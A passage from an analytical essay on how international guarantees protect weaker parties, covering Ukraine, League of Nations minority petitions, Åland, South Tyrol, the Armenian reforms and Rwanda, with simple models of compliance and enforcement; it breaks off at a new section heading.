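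Governments have since offered Ukraine stronger promises. Britain signed a ten-year security agreement with Ukraine in January 2024, and the United States signed one that June. Each promised to consult Ukraine within 24 hours of a new Russian attack and to provide help, but neither promised to send troops. In September 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron said 26 countries were ready to contribute to a force that would deploy once the fighting stopped. Britain and France signed a declaration of intent with Ukraine in January 2026 to send troops after a ceasefire, and later that month Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said the text of an American guarantee was ready to sign.

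### What could keep leverage in place

The exchange of fuel for warheads suggests paying the obligor in stages. This works while enough payments remain, but the timing problem returns as they run out. Suppose that a guarantor pays the obligor 1 every year that it keeps its promise, that the obligor values a payment 20 per cent less for each year it must wait, and that a breach would bring it a one-time gain of 3 but end the payments for good. With seven payments remaining, the first due in a year, the stream is worth about 3.2 to the obligor, so it complies. With six, the stream is worth about 2.95, so it breaches. If the payments have no end date, the remaining stream is always worth 4, so the obligor continues to comply.

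The European Union has used both methods. In 1998, while trying to join, Latvia made it easier for its Russian-speaking residents to become citizens, and the EU did not admit it until 2004. Membership resembles recognition in that the other members cannot expel a state once it has joined. But the EU still pays its members every year, and in December 2022 it suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds over concerns about the rule of law. Annual payments preserve some leverage after the main benefit has been granted, though a government that values its freedom of action more than the money can do without them.

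Another method is to make the penalty return by default. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a party that believed Iran was in serious breach could trigger a thirty-day period, after which the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

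The same agreement also shows how a revocable benefit can fail. The United States left it in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping within the agreed limits. An obligor is deterred by the difference between its position if it complies and its position if it does not. If the guarantor may withdraw the benefit in either case, L shrinks towards zero. A guarantor that wants to keep this leverage therefore has to be predictable, which is difficult for a democracy whose next government may dislike the bargain.

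Troops already in the country keep p from falling, because they do not have to fight their way in. The Treaty of Berlin lowered p in the Armenian territories. Krasner and Froats note that the Ottomans promised reforms to get Russian troops to leave, so the bargain removed the only force there that could have enforced it. Britain had its own reasons for wanting the Russians out, and a Russian garrison might well have served Russia better than the Armenians.

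The proposed force for Ukraine would address this weakness by putting foreign soldiers in the country before any new breach. But the plan depends on a ceasefire, and Putin said in September 2025 that Russia would regard foreign troops in Ukraine as legitimate targets. Russia can therefore keep the force out as long as it keeps fighting.

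## The weaker party's standing

Standing is a beneficiary's recognised ability to complain, be heard and act for itself, and it comes in degrees. Ukraine could at least reject a poor offer, appeal to other governments and defend itself. Romania's Jews in 1878 could do very little because they lacked standing.

- An *object of protection* appears in the promise but has no recognised way to invoke it. Romania's Jews were in this position.
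- An *informant* may tell the guarantor about a breach, but the guarantor decides whether to do anything about it.
- A *party* may open a case, see the other side's answer, reply to it and receive a ruling.
- A *self-governing body* has institutions of its own, such as a parliament, and often an ally abroad. It can withhold its consent and make a breach costly without waiting for a guarantor.

In the compliance condition, an informant mainly raises the chance of detection, m. A party can also raise the chance of enforcement, e, because the guarantor cannot quietly ignore the complaint. A self-governing body can add its own penalty.

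### How a complaint travelled through the League

Between the world wars, the League of Nations treated almost every protected minority as a source of information. Treaties and declarations bound seventeen states or territories to respect minority rights, but only a Council member could formally raise a breach. The British delegate, Arthur Balfour, pointed out in October 1920 that this meant taking on the duty of accusing another state. According to *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947), a United Nations memorandum on how the system had worked, no member ever opened a Council case this way. Every case began with a petition, which the Council had to add to the procedure because the treaties did not provide for it.

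Anyone could send a petition, including a single member of a minority. But in 1920 the Council adopted a report by the Italian delegate Tommaso Tittoni, under which a petition was only information and could not put a matter before the Council.

The League's Secretary-General first decided whether a petition was "receivable". Under rules of 1923, it had to concern rights in the treaties, come from a named and reliable source, avoid violent language and contain something that no recent petition had covered. It could not ask for the minority to separate from the state. If the petition was receivable, the Secretary-General sent it to the accused government, which had three weeks to say whether it would reply and two months to do so. The government could also dispute that the petition was receivable.

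The petition and the reply then went to the members of the Council. A committee of three, normally the Council's president and two members the president chose, examined the case. From 1925 the rules barred the accused state, its neighbours and the minority's kin state from the committee. This made the committee more impartial, but it also excluded the government most likely to take the minority's side.

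The committee met in private. It could ask the accused government for more information, and the government's representatives sometimes explained their case in person. It never heard a petitioner or sent anyone to investigate on the spot. Its members considered the merits of the complaint, how important the matter was, and how loyally the minority had behaved. They usually tried to negotiate a quiet settlement with the government. If that failed, they could refer the case to the Council or drop it.

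The Council met in public, so a petitioner could at last follow the case. But the accused government sat with the Council and had a full vote, while the petitioner had no seat or vote. Because the Council decided by unanimity, it could normally do nothing to which the accused government objected, so a member acting as rapporteur tried to find a solution that the government would accept.

The last resort was the Permanent Court of International Justice, where only states could appear. Under most of the treaties, any Council member could take a dispute there without the accused state's consent. Only Germany did, bringing three cases about Germans in Poland. It obtained one judgment and withdrew the other two cases in late 1933, after announcing that it would leave the League. The Council also asked the Court for five advisory opinions, three about Germans in Poland, one about Poles in Danzig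 and one about Greeks in Albania. So all eight matters concerned minorities with a kin state.

The petitioner's role thus ended almost as soon as the petition was sent. The rules did not require anyone to show petitioners the government's reply, so they could not correct it. JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* quotes a critic who said that petitioners saw the replies during the League's first four years, and that the Secretariat and the committees later introduced restrictions without the Council's express approval.

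In the 1929 reform debate, the Canadian delegate, Raoul Dandurand, proposed that the whole Council deal with petitions instead of the committees of three. According to the Press Association's *League Council*, the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, defended the committees. Chamberlain then sat on the three-member committee that considered the Canadian and German proposals, and JTA's *Minorities Question Main Point on League Council Agenda* reports that the committee rejected both. The changes the Council adopted included telling petitioners when their petition was not receivable, publishing annual statistics and letting committees publish their results if the accused government agreed.

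### The German settlers in Poland

One of the first petitions to go through the whole procedure came from German farmers in western Poland. Before the war, the Prussian state had settled them there to strengthen the German population in its Polish provinces. After independence, Poland refused to recognise many of their contracts and began to evict them.

The settlers had unusually good prospects because their complaint concerned property and law, and the documents were available. They petitioned in November 1921. The committee of three could not settle the matter and referred it to the Council, which asked Poland to hold off. Krasner and Froats recount that Poland rejected this request and the findings of a committee of jurists, and expelled the settlers.

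The Council then asked the Court for an advisory opinion. Poland objected that only individual Council members, not a committee, could raise a minority question. The Court rejected this argument in September 1923 and ruled against Poland on the evictions. It reasoned that a law that treats everyone alike on paper may still discriminate if in practice it burdens one group. Poland refused to let the settlers return, but eventually agreed to pay 2.7 million zlotys in compensation.

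The procedure produced a real penalty, but Poland had wanted the land in Polish hands and got it for a price it probably considered worth paying. Since the settlers were not a party to the case, the League could accept money in place of their return to the land without their agreement.

### How many petitions there were, and what became of them

Counts of the petitions differ widely. The League's own history, published in 1930 and cited by Shinohara, gives 350 petitions since 1921. Chałupczak (2012), in *Poland's Strategy to Neutralize the German Minority's Petitions*, uses a count by Herbert Truhart that reaches 525 by January 1931. Krasner and Froats give 473 for a much longer period, including 203 complaints about Poland. The United Nations memorandum reproduces the League's annual statistics, which began in June 1929, and Hansard (1937) records some further figures that British ministers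 gave to Parliament.

| Source of the count | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| League history, in Shinohara | 1921 to 1930 | petitions received | 350 |
| Truhart, in Chałupczak | 1920 to January 1931 | petitions submitted | 525 |
| Krasner and Froats | 1921 to 1938 | petitions received | 473 |
| United Nations | June 1929 to June 1939 | petitions received | 585 |
| United Nations | June 1929 to June 1939 | receivable petitions | 338 |
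| Hansard | 1932 to 1936 | receivable petitions, without supplementary ones | 122 |

Krasner and Froats's figure of 473 petitions to the League by 1938 is probably a count of receivable petitions only. The League received 585 petitions in the ten years to June 1939, only four of them in the last year, so the total by 1938 must have been higher than 473. A better estimate of the total is 350 + 585 − 57, or about 880. The 57 arrived in the year to May 1930, which both counts probably include. According to the League's history, about half of its 350 petitions were not receivable, which leaves 175. Adding the later 338 receivable petitions, and subtracting the 31 from 1929–30 to avoid counting them twice, gives 482, which is close to 473.

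Truhart's 525 also fits if most of the petitions from the year to May 1931 arrived before February. That was the busiest year on record, with 204 petitions, of which 73 were receivable, as ministers also told the Commons. The rush probably had something to do with the army's attacks on Ukrainian communities in Poland in 1930. The British count of 122 receivable petitions for 1932 to 1936 is lower than the League's 143 for roughly the same five years, mainly because it leaves out supplementary petitions, which added to an earlier complaint.

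Only 16 of those 122 petitions, or 13 per cent, reached the Council's agenda. Seventeen of the 122 were still pending when Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, reported the figures in July 1937. The committees or the Council had decided the other 105. In about two-thirds of these they found no breach of the treaties, and in the other 35 or so the petitioners received "some form of satisfaction".

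The one-third success rate rests on findings that the committees reached from files in which the government made the final submission, and nobody asked the petitioners whether they were satisfied. The figures also leave out people who never complained. Krasner and Froats report that Poland persecuted some of those who petitioned the League, which must have discouraged others. In the year to May 1939 the League received only four petitions. Minorities in eastern Europe had more to fear by then than in 1930, so they had probably stopped expecting help.

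The United Nations memorandum is more favorable, concluding that states on the whole respected minority rights and that no minority lived under a regime of persecution. It attributes this mainly to political conditions and less to the procedure. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with what Krasner and Froats describe in Poland, where, besides the attacks on Ukrainians, the authorities closed Belarusian schools and newspapers and tolerated pogroms against Jews. The second is more persuasive, because Czechoslovakia and the Baltic states treated most of their minorities fairly well under the same procedure that did little for the Ukrainians in Poland.

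### Upper Silesia

The industrial region of Upper Silesia had a different procedure. After a plebiscite in 1921, the League divided the region between Germany and Poland. In May 1922 the two states signed a fifteen-year convention protecting minorities on both sides of the new border.

Members of a minority could first complain to a local Minorities Office and, if that failed, to Felix Calonder, a former Swiss president who headed a Mixed Commission in the region. He accepted complaints from associations as well as individuals. Petitioners could then appeal to the League Council, and one article of the convention let them petition it directly. They could not speak before the Council, so they were not quite full parties, but the committee of three could no longer stop their case.

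People could also decide for themselves whether they belonged to the minority. Poland refused to admit some children to German schools because they did not know German. The Court ruled in 1928 that the authorities could not verify or dispute a person's claim to belong to a minority. Poland later kept out children who had failed a language test, and the Court ruled in 1931 that it could not do this either. In most other places a government could try to shrink its obligations by disputing who counted as a member.

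These rights made a large difference to what reached the Council. In April 1931 the foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, told the Commons that the Council had decided only eight petitions under the ordinary procedure since the League began (Hansard, 1931). His count excluded 32 petitions from Upper Silesia, four times as many as from all the other protected territories together.

Reaching the Council did not guarantee a petitioner much. In 1928 the Union of Poles in Germany complained of violence against Poles in German Upper Silesia, and the Council accepted Germany's explanation that it had punished the attackers. In 1932 the Council sent the Union's complaints back to the local procedure.

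The petitioners were also less independent than they looked. Chałupczak, who worked in the Polish archives, found that the Polish foreign ministry supervised the Union's petitions and decided when to submit them. Its diplomats drafted them, and the Union collected the evidence. Petitions could not demand anything that Poland would be unwilling to grant its own German minority. When Germans in Poland petitioned about their schools in 1931, the ministry asked for as many complaints as possible from Poles in Germany. After Poland and Germany signed a non-aggression declaration in January 1934, the Union stopped petitioning the Council, although Poles in Germany still had grievances under Hitler.

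But the ministry also tried to remove the causes of German complaints in Poland before the complaints could do any damage. The German minority's ability to complain therefore seems to have made Poland behave somewhat better.

### The Bernheim petition

In April 1933 a department store in Gleiwitz, in the German part of Upper Silesia, dismissed Franz Bernheim along with its other Jewish employees. Hitler's government had just begun to drive Jews out of public service and the professions. Bernheim moved to Prague and, with the help of Jewish organisations, petitioned the League Council in May. He complained about his dismissal and argued that the new anti-Jewish laws breached the 1922 convention wherever Germany applied them in Upper Silesia.

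The German delegate replied that internal laws could not override an international convention and that any breach must be a mistake by subordinate officials. Germany also disputed Bernheim's right to petition because he had no family origins in the region, but a committee of jurists upheld it. On 6 June the Council adopted a report that held Germany to its delegate's assurance. Germany and Italy abstained.

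Germany then suspended the anti-Jewish laws in Upper Silesia, although local Jews had to keep complaining to the Mixed Commission to make officials comply. When the convention expired in July 1937, the government extended its anti-Jewish laws, including the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, to the region.

Bernheim's case is the best evidence that standing can help against a state that doesn't want to meet its obligations. The same government ruled Jews in Breslau and Gleiwitz, less than 200 kilometres apart, but its laws treated them differently for four years. Jews in Breslau, like others in Germany outside Upper Silesia, could not petition the League because Germany had signed no minority treaty that covered them.

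It is difficult to tell from this comparison how much the procedure added, because Jews in Upper Silesia had both a right to equal treatment and a procedure for claiming it. The procedure probably added a good deal, since no member of the Council had raised the matter before Bernheim did, and a committee of three could otherwise have let it drop in private talks with Berlin.

The other weakness is that Germany had reasons to comply that had little to do with Bernheim. The convention also protected the much larger German minority in Polish Upper Silesia, and Germany was still militarily weak in 1933, so L in the compliance condition was fairly large. G was small because Germany gave up little by waiting: its part of the region had only about 10,000 Jews, and the convention would end in four years. Bernheim's petition made the breach public at a time when Germany did not yet want to face the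 consequences.

### The Åland Islands

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland, and about 97 per cent of their people were Swedish in 1920. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders campaigned to join Sweden. Finland responded in May 1920 with a law giving them self-government, and soon afterwards arrested two of their leaders for treason. The islanders rejected the offer.

Sweden and Finland let the League of Nations settle their dispute over the Åland Islands. In June 1921 the League's Council awarded the islands to Finland, under an agreement between the two states that strengthened the islanders' position. Schools taught in Swedish, islanders had the right to buy land before outsiders could, and newcomers had to wait five years to vote in local elections. The islands also had their own parliament, which could complain to the Council if Finland broke the guarantees.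 Finland had to forward the complaint with its comments, and the Council could consult the Permanent Court of International Justice on legal questions.

The settlement worked, although it did not give the islanders what they wanted most, and by 1939 they were petitioning to keep it. Finland and Sweden were planning to fortify some of the demilitarised islands, and an undated paper, *The League of Nations and the Protection of Minorities*, records that the islanders sent the League 10,786 signatures against any change. The Council did not approve the plan, though Soviet objections probably mattered more than the signatures.

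The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, and no other organisation took over its guarantee of Åland's autonomy. Finland nevertheless widened that autonomy in 1951 and again in a law that took effect in 1993. The Finnish parliament cannot change the autonomy law without the consent of Åland's parliament. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the islanders held their own referendum and kept their restrictions on land ownership through a special protocol.

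Åland is a useful test because the guarantor, the League of Nations, disappeared, and Finland kept complying for eighty years without expecting any penalty from it. Either the islanders' own institutions protected them or Finland did not want to break its word.

The second explanation has much to support it. Swedish is one of Finland's two national languages, and the Swedish-speaking minority on the mainland had considerable influence. Finland also wanted good relations with Sweden and had little to gain from assimilating some 20,000 islanders. But the arrests of 1920 suggest that Finland was not always so accommodating. It improved its offer because the islanders refused the first one and had Sweden's support.

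### South Tyrol

Italy was less willing to be bound. It acquired German-speaking South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War and, as one of the victorious great powers, did not have to sign a minority treaty, so the German speakers there could not even act as informants to the League of Nations. Mussolini's government banned German schools and encouraged Italians to settle in the region. In 1939 Hitler, the German speakers' most powerful potential ally, put good relations with Italy first and agreed with Mussolini to make them choose between moving to Germany and staying without any protection. About 75,000 people left.

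In September 1946 the Italian and Austrian foreign ministers, Alcide De Gasperi and Karl Gruber, signed an agreement that promised the German speakers of South Tyrol autonomy and equal rights. The Allies attached it to their peace treaty with Italy. Austria was still under Allied occupation and could not compel Italy to do anything, so the agreement was more a promise to a weak kin state than a guarantee.

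Italy kept the promise in a form that defeated much of its purpose. Its autonomy statute of 1948 gave most powers to a region that combined South Tyrol with the Italian-speaking province of Trento. As Krasner and Froats explain, German speakers were a majority in South Tyrol but a minority in the region as a whole, and Italian speakers continued to dominate industry and the administration.

Austria regained full sovereignty in 1955 and took the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, where the General Assembly urged Austria and Italy to negotiate. Meanwhile, the South Tyrolean People's Party, which most German speakers supported, was demanding separate autonomy for the province. On one night in June 1961, militants blew up dozens of electricity pylons. That year Italy set up a commission that included South Tyrolean politicians to propose reforms.

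The talks produced a package of 137 measures, which the People's Party approved by a narrow majority at a congress in 1969. A new autonomy statute took effect in 1972 and moved most of the region's powers to the provinces. It also let the German-speaking members of the provincial council challenge a law in Italy's Constitutional Court if they believed that it discriminated against their group, so the minority no longer depended on Vienna to make its case.

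Italy took another twenty years to carry out the package. Austria waited until the People's Party had voted to accept the result before formally declaring the dispute over in June 1992. The two states also accepted that the International Court of Justice could decide future disputes about the 1946 agreement.

South Tyrol suggests that stronger standing can change an obligor's behaviour, but several other things changed as well. The bombings made the old arrangement a burden to police, and Italy's centre-left governments of the 1960s were more willing to compromise than their predecessors. Austria had limited leverage, since in 1967 Italy blocked its talks with the European Economic Community, partly over the bombings. The dates do show that the People's Party influenced the outcome. Italy changed the statute only after the party had rejected the existing one, and Austria closed the dispute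 only with the party's consent.

### Did standing cause success?

A self-governing beneficiary can impose costs on the obligor through lawsuits, strikes, lost votes or a refusal to cooperate. If K stands for these costs, the compliance condition becomes

(m × e × L) + K > G

Suppose the guarantor's expected penalty for a breach is 2 and the obligor would gain 3 by breaching. With an informant, whose K is about zero, the obligor breaches. With a beneficiary whose K is 1.5, the total penalty rises to 3.5 and the obligor complies. If the guarantor then disappears, only the 1.5 remains and the obligor breaches, though it would still comply if its gain were only 1.

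A willing obligor is one with a small G. Finland's record since 1946 fits either a large K or a small G, so we cannot tell from the Åland case which mattered more. The Czechoslovak case shows that an obligor with a small G may comply even when the beneficiary is only an informant. Standing is therefore not always necessary, and it matters most when the obligor would rather break its word.

The evidence here is thinner but mostly favourable. The German settlers acted as informants and obtained money after the damage was done, whereas Bernheim had a right to be heard and obtained four years of protection from a far more hostile government. The German speakers of South Tyrol obtained more from Italy as they became better organised. Other pressures were present in each case, such as reciprocity in Upper Silesia and violence in South Tyrol, so standing may only have directed those pressures at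 a particular demand. That could still be valuable, because a guarantor or ally who does not know what the beneficiary needs may settle for something else, as the powers did over Romania's railway bonds.

Causation may also run the other way, with governments granting strong standing only to minorities whose rights they already intend to respect. This is a plausible account of Finland, which offered self-government before the League required it, but it fits Upper Silesia less well. *The League of Nations and the Protection of Minorities* cites letters from Erik Colban, the head of the League's Minorities Section, showing that Poland accepted the special clauses, which gave minorities there unusual rights, only after League officials pressured it.

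Strong standing can also make an obligor more hostile. Governments bound by the minority treaties complained that petitions served hostile propaganda and hindered national unity, and the German minority in Czechoslovakia eventually gave Hitler a pretext for dismembering the country. An obligor that expects self-government to lead to secession has much more to gain by suppressing it, so G rises along with K. Finland and Italy had less reason to fear secession, because Sweden had accepted the League's decision on Åland, and from 1946 Austria pressed for autonomy in South Tyrol without pursuing its claim to the territory. Sweden and Austria still wanted the promises to the minorities kept.

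## Monitoring and what it can and cannot do

Monitoring lets a guarantor learn of a breach in time to act. A beneficiary with strong standing can report a breach itself, but one with little or no standing depends on what outsiders see and whom they tell.

### From a breach to a decision

Monitors have to detect a breach, establish it publicly with evidence that the obligor cannot easily explain away, and get the report to someone with the authority to respond. A system can do the first two well and still fail at the third. In April 1993 Bacre Waly Ndiaye, a UN human rights investigator, spent ten days in Rwanda and found that killers were singling out members of the Tutsi minority purely for their ethnicity. His report, which the UN published that August, discussed whether this was genocide. Later the same month a UN team went to Rwanda to plan a peacekeeping force, apparently without knowing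 the report existed. The team's leader, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, told an independent inquiry set up by the UN in 1999 that he would have reconsidered how many troops to ask for if he had read the report.

Guarantors have learned of breaches in several ways. Complaints take little effort to gather and come from the people who know most, but they stop coming when those people are dead or too frightened to complain, as the League's dwindling petitions showed. A visiting investigator such as Ndiaye can check complaints on the spot, though only for a few days, and the obligor may have time to prepare. Resident staff can watch a situation change and recruit their own informants, but they need the obligor's permission to stay and can become its hostages. The Mixed Commission in Upper Silesia combined complaints with resident officials. Proposals for verifying agreements about AI face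 similar choices.

### The Armenian reform clause

Article 61 of the Treaty of Berlin obliged the Ottoman government to protect Armenians from Circassians and Kurds and to carry out reforms in the provinces where Armenians lived. The government was to report its progress periodically to the powers, who would "superintend" the reforms. The article provided no staff, deadline or penalty, and it made the Ottoman government the main source of information about its own conduct.

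In 1878 the British foreign secretary, Lord Salisbury, sent army officers to Anatolia as military consuls to oversee the reforms and report on them. The consuls described Kurdish raids, corrupt officials and courts that gave Christians little redress. By the end of 1879 the British ambassador, Henry Layard, was telling Salisbury that the few reforms so far were mostly meant to "throw dust in our eyes". The monitors had therefore detected the breach within eighteen months. In January 1880, according to Learoyd, Salisbury told Layard to avoid open threats.

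Salisbury's difficulty was that Britain had also promised, in the Cyprus Convention of 1878, to defend the sultan's Asian territories against Russia. He wanted the Ottoman Empire to serve as a barrier between Russia and India, and feared that coercion would drive the sultan to seek Russian protection. The sultan could see that Britain was unlikely to carry out its threats.

After returning as prime minister in 1880, William Gladstone tried to get the powers to act together. Their ambassadors delivered joint notes in June and September asking what the Ottoman government had done under Article 61, and received promises. A Foreign Office memorandum written between the two notes concluded that the promised reforms would be a considerable advance if carried out, but found no sign that the Ottomans intended to do so. The other powers lost interest, and in 1882 Gladstone withdrew the military consuls.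 Learoyd finds that the powers then took the absence of atrocity reports as a sign that the minorities accepted their situation. This was a poor inference, because withdrawing the consuls had left fewer people who might send such reports.

In the summer of 1894, Armenians at Sasun refused to pay taxes and demanded protection from Kurdish nomads. Irregular Kurdish forces, apparently under the direction of the Ottoman army, killed about 1,000 people. The government denied that anything had happened, then blamed the victims, and eventually set up an inquiry into "Armenian brigands". Over the next two years perhaps 100,000 Armenians died in further massacres.

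The ambassadors in Constantinople drew up a plan for a mixed Christian and Muslim police force with European advisers. In June 1895 the sultan rejected it, arguing that Article 61 let the powers ask what was happening but not force him to change anything. His argument was self-serving, but the article named no measures the powers could take.

By that autumn nobody could seriously dispute the facts, since British embassy staff had seen some of the killing in Constantinople. Salisbury, now prime minister as well as foreign secretary, proposed sending the fleet through the Straits, but his Cabinet refused in December. In October 1896 he asked the other powers to agree in advance to enforce any reform they all supported, but Russia declined. The massacres ended when the sultan decided to end them. Learoyd argues the episode left the Armenians worse off, because the sultan had learned he could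 attack them with impunity while the powers were divided.

The last reform plan tried to correct some of these faults. In February 1914, Russia and the Ottoman Empire agreed that two foreign inspectors-general would live in the eastern provinces, supervise the administration and police, and have the power to remove officials. They could have acted on some of their findings without waiting for six governments to agree. One of them, the Norwegian officer Nicolai Hoff, had reached Van when the First World War began. The Ottoman government then dismissed both inspectors and cancelled the agreement.

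The plan was never tested, but it would have depended heavily on Russia, the only power with an army on the border. In 1915, with Russia now an enemy, the Ottoman government began to deport and kill its Armenian population. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred thousand to 1.5 million. Britain, France and Russia publicly warned Ottoman ministers that they would hold them personally responsible, but they were already at war with the empire and had little else to threaten. German consuls in the region reported the killings to Berlin in detail. Germany was the empire's ally and had more influence in Constantinople than anyone else, but its government chose to protect the alliance.

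### Rwanda, 1993 to 1994

In Rwanda the monitors were soldiers already in the country. In August 1993 the Hutu-dominated government signed a peace agreement at Arusha with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel movement. The parties asked for a neutral international force to guarantee security throughout the country, help protect civilians, search for hidden weapons and deal with armed gangs.

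The parties had asked for a guarantor, but the Security Council offered much less, something closer to a monitor. Its resolution of October 1993 created a mission, UNAMIR, to "contribute to the security" of the capital, Kigali, within a weapons-free area that the parties would establish. The Council left out a proposal that the mission help recover weapons. Dallaire's planning team had estimated that the job required 4,500 troops, but UN officials doubted that the Council would agree and requested 2,548. The United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100.

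The monitoring produced a precise warning. On 11 January 1994 Dallaire, who now commanded the force, cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia. The informant said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the best equipped in the mission. The informant offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected his family.

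Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, though he admitted the offer might be a trap. The UN's peacekeeping department, headed by Kofi Annan, forbade the raid because it thought a raid would exceed the mandate and might lead to the use of force. It told the mission to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, whose own party ran the militia. Habyarimana promised to investigate and never reported back. The head of his party reportedly responded by ordering that weapons be distributed faster.

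UN officials did not brief Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali or the Security Council about the cable, and the UN inquiry considered this a serious mistake. The Council might not have acted even if it had been briefed. The mission had passed the warning to the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States in Kigali, so two permanent members of the Council had access to it. Only Belgium, which had soldiers at risk, is on record among the three as asking for a stronger mandate in the following weeks. Telling the whole Council might have helped Nigeria and other members that later argued for reinforcing the mission, but they would still have needed other states to supply and equip the troops.

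On 6 April somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane, and within hours soldiers and militia began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu politicians. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day. Belgium decided to bring its troops home and lobbied for the whole mission to leave. On 11 April Belgian soldiers left a school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had taken refuge, and the militia and soldiers waiting outside massacred many of them. Ten days later the Security Council voted unanimously to cut the mission to about 270.

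The force did not work as one of Walter's trip wires. The militia correctly expected that an attack would drive the guarantor out instead of drawing it in. UN officials had unintentionally encouraged this strategy. They had repeatedly told the Rwandan government that they would withdraw the mission unless the peace process advanced, although they knew from the cable that extremists wanted the mission gone.

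The Council reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops. By 25 July, after the Rwandan Patriotic Front had defeated the government and ended the genocide, the mission had 550 troops. About 800,000 people had died. The United Nations inquiry thought that even the original force of 2,500 should have been able to stop or at least limit the early massacres, but the force was poorly equipped, and its soldiers had orders not to fire unless fired upon.

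UNAMIR had promised to help secure Kigali and had placed guards on threatened politicians. Killers took some of these politicians from their homes while the guards stood by or fled. A defender of the Council could say, as Derby said of Luxembourg, that it never promised what the parties had wanted, but the guarantee was tested and abandoned on at least these narrower promises.

### What better information is worth

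In both cases the guarantors knew a great deal and did little. The compliance condition, m × e × L > G, explains why more information would have helped so little. In the earlier example, L was 10 and better monitoring raised the chance of detection, m, from 0.5 to 0.9. That adds 3.2 to the expected penalty if the chance of enforcement, e, is 0.8, but only 0.2 if e is 0.05. Better monitoring does not change e, so it adds little deterrence when the guarantor is reluctant to enforce.

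Monitoring can even weaken deterrence if the guarantor ignores the reports. An obligor that breaks its word in secret may be unsure how the guarantor would respond, but it loses that uncertainty once the guarantor finds out and does nothing. The United Nations inquiry believed that the refusal to raid the weapons cache had this effect on the Interahamwe. If an ignored report cuts e from 0.4 to 0.1 while monitoring raises m from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 0.9.

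Armenia and Rwanda are extreme cases, and monitoring does more where the party that made the promise has less to gain by breaking it. If each side would comply but fears that the other is cheating, a monitor can reassure them both without punishing anyone, which may partly explain why the UN's observers did better in Mozambique than in Angola. Krasner and Froats add that monitoring makes it harder for a later government to break a promise secretly, and can strengthen people inside the country who want the promise kept. Those people need enough freedom to use what the monitors find. In Rwanda, the Interahamwe's plans included killing such people, and the presidential guard murdered several on the first morning of the genocide.

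### Whether exposure changes the guarantor's will

Monitoring might also influence the guarantor. A government that would ignore a confidential cable may find it harder to ignore a published finding, because voters and allies can see it breaking its promise. In the enforcement condition, p × (S + R) > C, publicity raises R, the loss of reputation. If p is 0.5, S is 1, R is 2 and C is 3, the left side is 1.5 and the guarantor does nothing. If publicity raises R to 6, the left side is 3.5 and the guarantor acts.

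In October 1998, under threat of NATO air strikes, Yugoslavia accepted unarmed international observers in Kosovo. The following January they found the bodies of about 45 Kosovo Albanians in the village of Račak, and the head of the mission, the American diplomat William Walker, publicly blamed Yugoslav forces. NATO renewed its threat and began bombing in March, after peace talks had failed. The observers' public finding probably hastened the decision to bomb, but NATO was already close to using force. It had threatened strikes before the observers arrived and had aircraft nearby, and its members were worried about refugees and a wider Balkan war.

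It had much further to go in the 1890s. British newspapers reported the Armenian massacres, and Gladstone came out of retirement to argue that Britain had the right to act alone. The outcry helped persuade Salisbury that he should do something, but it did not reduce the risk of a war with Russia or make it easier to get a fleet through the Straits. With p at 0.2 and the other values as before, Britain would have acted only if R exceeded 14.

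Publicity may matter more than this if a guarantor can save its reputation merely by trying, but then it also encourages gestures. Joint notes, inquiries and resolutions show the public that a government is doing something, and they are much easier than sending troops. The Security Council voted in May 1994 to send more soldiers to Rwanda partly because television had been showing bodies floating down a river from the country. Governments then failed to send the soldiers, and this attracted less attention than the vote.

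A guarantor can also dispute how to describe what everyone has seen. In the spring of 1994 several governments avoided calling the killings in Rwanda genocide, since the word would have implied a duty to act. Their reluctance suggests that they expected public findings to have some force. In September 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Senate that genocide had taken place in Darfur, in western Sudan, and that this finding did not require any new American action. So the label was less binding than governments had feared in 1994.

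Exposing a failure can still affect the next promise. At the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), the inquiry's chairman, former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, blamed a lack of resources and commitment, and so implicitly the states that had withheld them. The Security Council took four months to hold a meeting specifically on the report, according to a United Nations press release (2000). But the Council had already begun to write stronger mandates in October 1999, when it authorised peacekeepers in Sierra Leone to protect civilians under imminent threat of violence. It has given most large missions similar instructions since, though governments still decide for each mission whether to provide the soldiers.

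## The cost of enforcement and who pays it

A guarantor may know of a breach, want to stop it and have the strength to do so, yet do nothing because it would lose too much by acting. Enforcement cost, C in the enforcement condition p × (S + R) > C, is the total of these losses. It includes soldiers' lives, money, damage from the obligor's retaliation and the loss of useful relations with it.

A guarantor may fail to act because enforcement costs too much or because it has little interest in the outcome, and the two are easy to confuse. A rough test is whether the guarantor would welcome compliance that cost it nothing. Salisbury would have welcomed Ottoman reforms in 1879 and objected only to coercion, so his obstacle was cost. France would have lost by successful complaints under the minority treaties even if enforcing them had cost it nothing, so its obstacle was interest. Lowering the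 cost of enforcement might therefore have persuaded Salisbury to act, but not France.

Whether a guarantor enforces depends on the cost of enforcement at the moment of breach. Signing a guarantee costs little, and the guarantor may sincerely expect the cost of enforcement to stay low. By the time of the breach, however, the obligor may have rearmed or the guarantor may be fighting elsewhere. The obligor also chooses when to breach. Suppose that p × (S + R) is 4, and that C is 2 in nine years out of ten but 6 in the tenth. The average cost is only 2.4, but an obligor that can see the cost will wait for the tenth year, when C exceeds 4.

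### Several guarantors and one bill

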